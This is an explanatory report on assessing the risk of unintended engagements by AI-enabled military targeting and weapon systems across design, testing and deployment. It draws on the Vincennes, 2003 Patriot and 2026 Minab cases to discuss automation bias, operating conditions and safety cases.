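# Unforeseen behaviour and accidental intervention by AI systems: assessing the risk in development, testing and deployment

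## What the risk is and why each phase needs its own assessment

Armed forces use machine learning to find targets, rank them and, in some weapons, attack them. An AI-enabled system is one in which a learned model does part of the sensing, judging or acting. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The system also includes the sensors, the remaining software, the operators and the procedures they follow, and an accident can start in any of them.

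An accidental intervention occurs when such a system acts on the world in a way that nobody responsible for it intended, such as when a driverless car brakes hard for a shadow or a missile turns toward the wrong ship. An engagement is the use of force against a particular target, and an accidental intervention that takes this form is an unintended engagement.

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm if the conditions around it are bad enough. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. A gun that can swing low enough to fire across a road is a hazard at any hour, but the risk is far greater at noon, when there is traffic, than at three in the morning.

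Suppose that a military base defends itself against small drones with an AI-enabled system that tracks 1,000 objects a month. Ten are hostile drones, and the other 990 are harmless light aircraft, birds and civilian drones. The system flags 98% of the hostile drones, but it also flags 1% of the harmless objects as hostile, and each of these is a false alarm. In an average month, the base therefore gets about ten correct alarms and about ten false ones. About half the alarms are false despite the low error rate because harmless objects greatly outnumber hostile ones.

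### From sensor reading to effect

A radar picks up a faint reflection from one of those objects four kilometres away. Tracking software joins successive reflections into a path with a speed and a height, and a camera turns towards the object. To classify the object, the learned model uses the path and the image to compute a score for how closely it resembles the hostile drones in the training data, and the system marks it as hostile if the score passes a threshold. The software then puts the object on the operator's screen, ranks it against anything else in the air and recommends a jammer or an interceptor. Someone authorises the use of force, the interceptor flies, and wreckage falls on whatever is below.

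An error at any of these steps can carry through to the next. A weak reflection produces a ragged path, which in turn produces a doubtful score. If that score just clears the threshold, the display shows the same red symbol as it would for a high score, so the person looking at it may not be able to tell that the score was doubtful.

The two main types of system differ in how people authorise force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets official American policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. People still authorise the force, but in advance and in general terms. They set the type of target, the area and the hours, and leave the choice of particular targets to sensors and software. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or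 actions, and a person decides on each one at the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the path from a false identification to harm as direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision support, because in the second case someone has to believe the output and act on it. At the invented base, the system would engage about ten harmless objects in an average month if it fired by itself, and about two if an operator caught eight of the ten.

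In practice, an operator might not catch eight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and speed makes it worse because faster recommendations leave less time to check each one. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator may end up passively approving whatever the software proposes, which would make the decision-support system effectively an autonomous weapon.

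Decision-support software also affects earlier stages of an attack than autonomous weapons do. The same study divides military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision-support software can nominate and rank targets in the second. An error may therefore be in a target list long before anyone fires, and the person who authorises the attack may have had no part in making the list.

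The hardware doesn't settle which type a system belongs to either. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it engages the selected target independently. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but its users have reportedly run it so that an operator must approve each engagement. People can therefore assess such a system only in a given mode, under given rules and in a given place. The official terms may also change, since the White House ordered the Pentagon in the summer of 2026 to review and update the 2023 policy within 90 days.

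### What counts as a failure

The glossary of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so an attack on the intended target can still qualify.

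The definition depends on intention, which needs careful interpretation when a person approves each attack. If an operator approves fire on a light aircraft that the software has labelled a drone, any useful reading of the definition has to count the attack as unintended. The operator meant to stop a hostile drone, even though they did, in one sense, intend to hit the object on the screen. Otherwise, an accident caused by a false label would count as a deliberate decision. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so a standalone program that ranks targets may fall outside it, even though its errors can also kill people.

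The glossary's account of failure is wide. A failure is any real or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed, and the U.S. Department of Defense lists these causes: human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (false signals that pass for genuine ones), decoys, other enemy countermeasures, and situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated. As a checklist this is good. As a diagnosis it is less so, because it puts under one word four things that call for different remedies. At the base they might look like this:

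1. Breakdown: a camera mount works loose, and the system aims at the object next to the drone.
2. A correct system outside its operating conditions: a unit moves a system built for the desert to the coast, and it flags gulls.
3. Unforeseen behaviour with nothing broken: a drone passes close to a light aircraft, the tracking software merges the two paths, and the aircraft keeps the drone's label.
4. Manipulation: an opponent broadcasts false position signals, so that a passing civilian drone appears to be diving at the fuel depot.

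Operating conditions are the places, times, targets, weather and opposition for which people designed and tested a system. Unforeseen behaviour is any behaviour that the developers, testers and users did not predict, whether or not a component broke. The case of the merged paths needs its own entry because every component met its specification and the system was where it was supposed to be. The fault lay in how the components combined, so inspecting them one at a time would never have revealed it. Manipulation is an opponent's deliberate interference with a system's inputs, training data, software or links to make it act wrongly.

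Calling all of these "malfunctions" leads people to the wrong remedies. Spare parts and maintenance can fix the loose camera mount but not the problem with gulls. For that, the unit needs a rule, or preferably a technical lock, that keeps the system where it was tested until someone has tested it elsewhere. The merged paths call for analysis of how components interact. Manipulation calls for security work, and its likelihood has to be estimated differently because an opponent can study the system. An error rate measured against birds will hold as long as the birds and the surroundings stay much the same, but an opponent who finds a trick that works will use it again, probably when it does the most harm. The categories overlap, since much manipulation consists of deliberately pushing a system outside its operating conditions, and a single accident can involve several of them.

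The U.S. Department of Defense states that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not "never engaging targets". A base-defence system that never fired would never hit a light aircraft, but it would also let in all ten drones. Assessors cannot finish an assessment until they know how much risk is acceptable and who decides.

### The 2019 principle and the reasons for it

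The duty to assess risk at every phase has support in an international text. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and its member states have used it as the main forum for discussing autonomous weapons. In November 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, printed in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under principle (g), work on emerging technologies in "any weapons systems" should include assessing the risks and taking steps to reduce them during design, development, testing and deployment. This principle dates from 2018. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the states had finalised their list at the end of that year and added only one paragraph in 2019, on the interaction of people and machines.

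"Any weapons systems" extends the principle well beyond fully autonomous weapons. In other respects the principle is limited. It uses the word "should", the states affirmed the list without prejudice to later discussions, and it does not specify who assesses the risk, by what method or against what standard. Some governments have since added detail. In *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States named risks including civilian casualties, unintended engagements, loss of control of the system and acquisition by terrorist groups. They also listed measures against unintended engagements, including limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of a system's operation, and steps to reduce automation bias.

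States already carry out legal reviews of whether their forces could lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare, but a lawful weapon can still have accidents. The U.S. government took the position in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not in itself a violation of the law of war. If that is right, a legal review may properly approve a system that will occasionally hit the wrong target, and someone else has to assess how often that will happen, how serious the harm will be and what would make it rarer.

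One reason to assess the risk in every phase is that some choices become very hard to undo. Suppose that the developers of the base-defence system sort their training images into "drone" and "not drone". The model then has no basis for telling a hostile drone from a farmer's, and an operator cannot fix this later by adjusting a setting. Fixing it means gathering and labelling new data and retraining the model, and also redesigning the hardware if the available sensors cannot pick up the difference either. At the design stage, the developers could make the same correction in a meeting. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can require people to take targeting decisions, such as what types of object count as targets, during design and development. Engineers then make decisions about the use of force, perhaps years before any engagement, and those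 decisions are already built in if assessment begins with the finished product. The U.S. government gives a similar reason for consulting lawyers early, which is that their concerns can then shape the weapon.

Other failures show up only in the field. If the model reliably mistakes an unusual kind of light aircraft for a drone, and that aircraft passes the base once a year on average, a month-long trial has about an 8% chance of encountering it. Blanchard and Bruun note that systems containing AI can fail in ways that users find hard to predict or barely notice, and that some faults come to light only after significant harm. Before a system is fielded, U.S. officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operation, a condition that would make little sense if the U.S. Department of Defense expected testing to find everything.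 Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that risk evaluation begins in the design phase and "gains specificity" through simulations, tests, exercises and limited first deployments. Assessors know little early on, when they can still change almost anything, and by the time they know a great deal, they can change much less.

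A finding can also stop being true when conditions change. If the base-defence system were moved to a stretch of coast with five times as many harmless objects in the air, false alarms would rise from about ten a month to about fifty, even if the same software still flagged only 1% of those objects. The risk to anyone flying nearby would then be five times what the assessors accepted. In practice the error rate would probably change too, because the birds and the light would differ from those in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

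A software update can invalidate a finding even if the system stays in the same place. Training the model to recognise a new type of drone can change how it scores types of bird it already knew, since both depend on the same learned parameters. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore requires tests after each change, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded and to identify any new operating states. Opponents also adapt, by sending more of the drones that get through. Under the department's directive, a substantial change in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures is grounds for sending an autonomous weapon back through senior review, if the change takes it outside what the reviewers approved.

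### Whether one thorough review would do

Whoever pays for these assessments may reasonably ask why a single careful review just before deployment would not be enough. Such a review has several advantages. The reviewers could examine the actual system instead of design drawings and promises, and one named body would make the decision and answer for it. When assessment is spread over five teams and several years, each team can assume that another has caught the problem, and paperwork can pile up without anyone examining the system closely.

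Delay may also lead to deaths. Each month that the base waits for its system, ten hostile drones arrive and the defenders must meet them some other way. US officials now complain about delay with this kind of weapon. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told reporters that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In a memorandum that followed, dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the memorandum is directed at the long approval processes for buying and fielding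 such weapons. It keeps legal reviews but changes the official through whom the services forward them.

A competent risk assessment records the harm that delay could cause. What Shanahan calls "risk to mission" includes the harm of not having a weapon as well as the harm of having a bad one. The harm from delay is a reason to avoid long approval queues at any stage, but it does not particularly support leaving all the scrutiny until the end. The final review is the worst time to find a serious fault. If reviewers learn in the last month that the model cannot tell hostile drones from civilian ones, they can hold the system back for a year or field it as it is, and if the threat is already present they will probably be under pressure to field it. Finding the same fault at the design stage would have caused less delay.

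A single review also covers only the software, surroundings and opposition that the reviewers considered. Once any of these changes, the approval no longer describes the system in use, however thorough the review was. Repeating the entire review after every update would be absurd, and the American rules do not require it. Under them, automated tools do the retesting where feasible, and only a substantial change calls for a new senior review. Some of the work can continue while the system is in service. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in use and restricts or stops it when it crosses set limits. At the base, it might withdraw permission to fire if alarms in one day exceeded some multiple of the usual number. Somebody has to choose the limits and leave room for the monitor during design, because a review at the end is too late to do this.

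The worry about paperwork is harder to dismiss, and the best answer to it is a shared safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. If the designers start one and the testers and the unit in the field keep it up to date, they can see which claims a change calls into question. When the base-defence system moves to the coast, the existing evidence no longer supports the claim about false alarms, and the teams must collect new data. They can keep the claim that an interceptor destroys itself if it misses, provided that none of the evidence for it depended on the desert.

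## How accidental attacks have happened

Investigators have reconstructed a few accidental attacks almost second by second, and their findings are the best guide to how a fault in one part of a system can lead to an unintended attack. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot and the cruiser's Aegis combat system were automated, but neither used machine learning. They followed rules that programmers had written and engineers could read. Machine learning may have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, but much less is publicly known about that attack.

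### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian military. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, running 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

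Aegis linked the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, and recorded the sensor data and the buttons operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony. Distances below are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What the Aegis data showed | What the crew did or reported |
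|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | The aircraft sending a civilian code | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | Range 28 miles and closing | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Kept sending radio warnings; the captain held fire at 20 miles |
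| 06:53 | Range 15 to 16 miles, still climbing | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | Climbing through 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Launched two missiles, which hit 21 seconds later |

The F-14 label came from the ship's identification equipment, which sends a coded radio query and reads the code that an aircraft's transponder sends back. The airliner was replying correctly with its civilian code, but an operator at a separate console saw, once and briefly, a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. That console covered only an area the operator had selected around the airport, which did not follow the aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and reviewed the findings, thought the signal had plausibly come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the atmosphere was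 carrying radio signals unusually far that day.

Even without the F-14 mistake, the crew would have been suspicious of the aircraft from the start. Guidance for American forces in the Gulf told them to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist later ordered corrected. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 mistake had changed little, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft in the same way. This argument partly defends the crew, but it also suggests that the guidance was badly suited to an airport with civilian traffic, since an airliner that did not answer the radio had few ways to show that it was not a threat.

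The error about altitude is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitude information until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the sailor who passed track information around the control room began reporting that it was descending. He kept repeating this, eventually shouting, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same figures in front of him but did not check them. He testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" contributed, meaning that people who expect an attack interpret what they see to match that expectation.

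In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the U.S. Navy's historian, offers another explanation. He writes that the captain asked about the aircraft by the track number 4474. By then the computers had switched the airliner to 4131, the number another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it, and had given 4474 to an American jet descending towards a carrier over the Gulf of Oman. The captain was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. This would explain that answer, but it less obviously explains the repeated reports of falling altitude. Fogarty's team never fully reconciled the crew's reports with the tapes. The two explanations lead to different remedies, because better training does little about a computer that reuses track numbers during a fight.

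Other people had information that could have stopped the attack. A sailor on Vincennes looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it. Cox partly blames the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily without any of the electronic emissions of a fighter and concluded it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

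The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crowe noted that the first came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire and doubted that it determined the decision. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. The captain testified that it was one piece of information among many.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that the operators were to blame. Crowe likewise held that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended changes to the design. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what others told him aloud. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Designers could have found this weakness on paper by working through a case in which an unknown aircraft approaches while the captain is busy with boats.

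Testers could have found it too, by putting a tired crew through a surface battle while an airliner climbed out of a shared airport. After the accident, Crist proposed building stress into battle simulations. The decision to send the ship to the Gulf was another chance to catch the problem. Aegis radar normally detects aircraft far enough away to give a crew time to think, but Crowe acknowledged that this advantage could be "severely eroded" close to an airfield on land. He still defended the deployment because an Aegis cruiser was the best available protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles. He may well have been right about that, but the ship still needed a better way of recognising airliners before it was sent.

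The last opportunity to prevent the attack was aboard the ship. Captain William Rogers had rearranged his air-defence team for the Gulf, moving his best officer to the seat beside him and putting an inexperienced one in that officer's place. Crist considered the change tactically sound and its consequence hard to foresee, but in hindsight he found that it had removed a double check on the information reaching the captain.

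Crowe initially gave the public the crew's version, that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statement with Fogarty's findings, which put the airliner inside the corridor, climbing at between 400 and 475 miles an hour. Without the tapes, the mistaken account might not have been corrected.

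### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas that Patriot defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one. American units carried out eleven engagements, and in the other two they destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

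The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time, and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew queried its identification transponder, got no reply, and fired in self-defence without breaking any rules.

Patriot's software classified missiles mainly by how they flew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

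A working transponder would have prevented the attack, so the British investigators looked closely at why there was no reply. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted code or a simpler unencrypted one. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit display might not reveal. Ground staff had checked the encrypted code before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes, which may have been harder to obtain because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Without that equipment, the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had only a limited view of the other aircraft in the sky.

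The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and a flight route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported a simpler public explanation from U.S. Central Command officials, who attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The accident would not have happened without that failure, but some of the other factors were also necessary, and an aircraft's safety should not depend on a transponder that can fail unnoticed.

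After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby so that none could fire. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the sequence in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. But in automatic mode, a launcher in ready status would immediately fire at anything the software had classified as a missile, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false missile's predicted position, it switched on its seeker, which picked up the Navy jet.

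This second accident resembles the merged paths at the hypothetical base. Using automatic mode against ballistic missiles and keeping launchers on standby after the Tornado accident were both reasonable, but together they meant that an order to prepare the launchers would cause them to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Someone could have caught the problem when the change was made by checking what each order would do in each mode.

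An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. Thomas Ricks's December 2004 newspaper report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, described an investigation that traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. The military had taken more than 20 months to release the investigation's findings.

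#### What the Army knew beforehand

Of the eleven times American Patriot units fired, two (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. Measured against about 41,000 coalition flights, the rate is roughly one in 20,000, which makes the system seem very safe. The rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, as harmless objects outnumber drones at the invented base. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the field had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

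Some people already knew about these problems. The encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a robust fix. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how people and the system worked together, found that a series of operational tests had also exposed the misclassification. Engineers had not fully corrected it in later software, and crew training had not covered it.

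Some of the trouble began with Patriot's automatic mode, which borrowed logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects would be found there, and a false alarm would be of little concern. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, so the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles and came away with great confidence in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Each of these decisions changed the system's intended use and was a reason to assess it again.

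Hawley had warned of all this in an unpublished paper in 1992. His later accounts are partly about his own vindication, which may bias them. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no stake in proving him right, criticised the same habit of trusting the software. The Army's board, which Hawley quotes, judged Patriot too lethal a weapon for crews with so little training.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, tried to prevent another by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, with new software, displays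 and training to support them.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, early in the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and most of the victims were children, according to an Associated Press reconstruction published by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

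Reported death tolls vary. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gave a figure of 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik gave a toll of more than 170 in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), which relayed CNN's reporting. Four months after the attack, there was no complete public list of the dead, and nobody outside the military could say how many munitions had hit the school.

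Press accounts attribute the strike to a chain of errors, though no published official finding has confirmed this. They report that the target data were out of date, that someone had recorded a correction in a tool not linked to the targeting database, and that the military skipped reverifying the target. They also point to the pace of strikes and to earlier cuts in civilian-protection staff.

Suppose the invented base kept a list of places from which opponents launched drones, and one of these had since become a flying club. An analyst noted the change in a log, but the log did not update the list. The base might then attack the club even if the learned model classified every object in the air correctly. A test of the model's false alarms would not reveal this, because the error is in a record that the test does not check. To find it, testers would have to enter a correction and check whether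 it reaches the list of targets.

#### The dispute about AI's part

The Pentagon's Maven software is a decision-support system that helps staff find and select targets. In March, Semafor's sources blamed the strike on people, not AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials on an unreleased Pentagon review and reported that the military had relied too much on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

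These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Petraeus was stating a belief about who approved the strike, and a person can approve a strike while relying too heavily on the software that proposed it. A human error in the database also does not rule out a failure in Maven. For example, Maven could have ranked the site highly because of an old record supplied by people, and made the record look current by not showing its age. It is unknown whether anything like this happened. Investigators could find out from records of what data Maven read, how it presented the site, how long the reviewers spent on it, and how often they rejected Maven's other recommendations.

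*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That description may be fair, but the developer was commenting from outside the inquiry, within a month of the attack, and the comment is not evidence about what Maven did.

The word "accident" is also disputed. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Officers may not have meant to hit a school and may still have failed in their legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Such an attack would be an unintended engagement in the engineering sense, but that would not excuse anyone.

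#### What the Pentagon has published

A U.S. official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. But President Donald Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us." Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

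Reports about the inquiry's progress are confusing because there appear to be two pieces of work. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, distinguishes a delayed intelligence review from an investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members who took part in the strike. This may explain why the intelligence review was unfinished in July, while Bloomberg's sources said in October that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. The delay to the intelligence review is particularly important here because that review is more likely than the investigation to explain how an outdated record survived.

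In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would come out after 3 November at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October.

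Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. More automated checking could help if the software compares a target record with recent images or with other databases. But if it relies on the same outdated record, it will repeat the error, and reviewers may mistake the result for independent confirmation.

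If the press accounts are right, the first chance to prevent the strike came when designers decided which tools would feed the targeting database, and the last came when staff were due to verify the target. The assessment of the system's operating conditions also needed to cover the pace of strikes. A procedure that works when a team reviews ten targets a day may fail at a hundred, and with fewer specialists in civilian protection it would fail at a lower number.

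### What the cases have in common, and how far they can be trusted

In the two older cases, and in Minab if the reports are correct, someone had already noticed or recorded the information needed to prevent the attack. The Vincennes's consoles showed the aircraft climbing, Carlson had recognised it as an airliner, and Army testers had seen Patriot misclassify its targets. In Minab, an analyst had apparently corrected the record. In each case the information either didn't reach the person authorising force, or was available in the room but nobody read it. For an assessor, how corrections reach that person therefore matters as much as the accuracy of any sensor or model.

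The cases support conflicting conclusions about trusting machines. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed software that was wrong. The officers on Vincennes believed each other over the ship's own data, which were right, and Carlson doubted his own correct reading because a better system was nearby. An instruction to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been useless or harmful on Vincennes. The crews lacked a quick way to check a specific claim, such as whether an aircraft was descending. Experiments on automation bias provide evidence about how reliably people make such checks when they can.

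The default in both cases was also to assume a threat. American ships treated tracks from Iran as hostile until they were shown not to be, and Patriot's criteria were broad enough to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world. Both choices reduce the chance of missing a real attack but increase the risk to passing aircraft. Someone has to make that trade-off, but in neither case did the people who set the default have to confront its effect on ordinary traffic until after the shootdown.

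These three accidents were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often such practices lead to disaster. Crews trust their colleagues' reports every day, usually with good results, but inquiries don't examine uneventful days. The same procedures, which relied on speed and trust, led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew and also stopped nine ballistic missiles. To learn whether a practice is dangerous, an assessor would have to compare accidents with near misses and uneventful operations, and armed forces rarely publish the records needed for this comparison.

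Even the Patriot figures, which include a count of flights, allow only a rough estimate of the shootdown rate. If such shootdowns occurred at random, two in 41,000 flights would give a 95% confidence interval of about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700 for the true rate. The shootdowns were not really random, because the units changed their procedures after the first one, and many of the flights may never have passed near an American Patriot battery.

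All three cases are American, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the armed forces whose members fired. Some of it is unusually candid, but an inquiry into whether an officer deserves punishment will concentrate on the officer and pay less attention to design decisions made twenty years earlier. Such accidents have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy jet, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

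The older accidents provide a good deal of evidence about displays, training, rules and communications, which an AI-enabled system also needs, but very little about the errors that a learned model adds. In the Tornado case, British investigators could look up the criteria in Patriot's computer and judge them too broad. A learned model has no such list to read because its criteria are spread across its numerical parameters, so a similar fault would show up only in how the model behaved.

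## Before development: setting the intended use, its limits and the tolerable risk

Assessors have to compare what a learned model does with what it was supposed to do, because nobody can read its criteria the way British investigators read Patriot's. To make that comparison, they need a written statement of intended use, which the people who commission the system should write before anyone gathers training data. If the developers write it afterwards, it will probably describe whatever they built.

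The statement covers what the system is for, which targets it may engage, where and when, against what opposition, who else will be present, and what it must never do. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes keeping a similar record for each autonomous capability in a weapon, such as navigation or target recognition. Developers would list each capability's intended uses, its known risks, the outside networks and inputs it depends on, and the ways users might misuse it. They would revise the entry whenever the intended use changed. Conn and colleagues want this much detail because an error in one capability can cause errors in others. At the invented base, the entry for the tracking software would include how it works with the classifier, which might prompt someone to ask what happens when two paths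 cross. The base also needs a statement for the whole system, since no single component determines how often an interceptor flies at the wrong object.

### Vague and testable statements

Suppose the first draft at the base reads: "The system will defend the base against hostile drones in all conditions while minimising risk to civilians." Nobody would object to this, and no test could show that the system had failed to meet it. The table pairs similar phrases with ones a tester could check.

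| Question | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Which targets? | Hostile drones | Uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg, within 2 km of the fence, heading for the base without flight clearance |
| Where and when? | All conditions | This desert site, day and night, with visibility above 2 km |
| What opposition? | Current and future threats | Up to three drones at once, of five listed types, with jamming of satellite navigation |
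| Who else is there? | Civilian traffic | About 990 harmless tracks a month, five of them light aircraft; a village to the east |
| What must it never do? | Endanger civilians | Engage an aircraft with people aboard; fire towards the village |
| How well must it work? | High accuracy | Flag at least 98% of hostile drones and at most 1 in 10,000 harmless objects |

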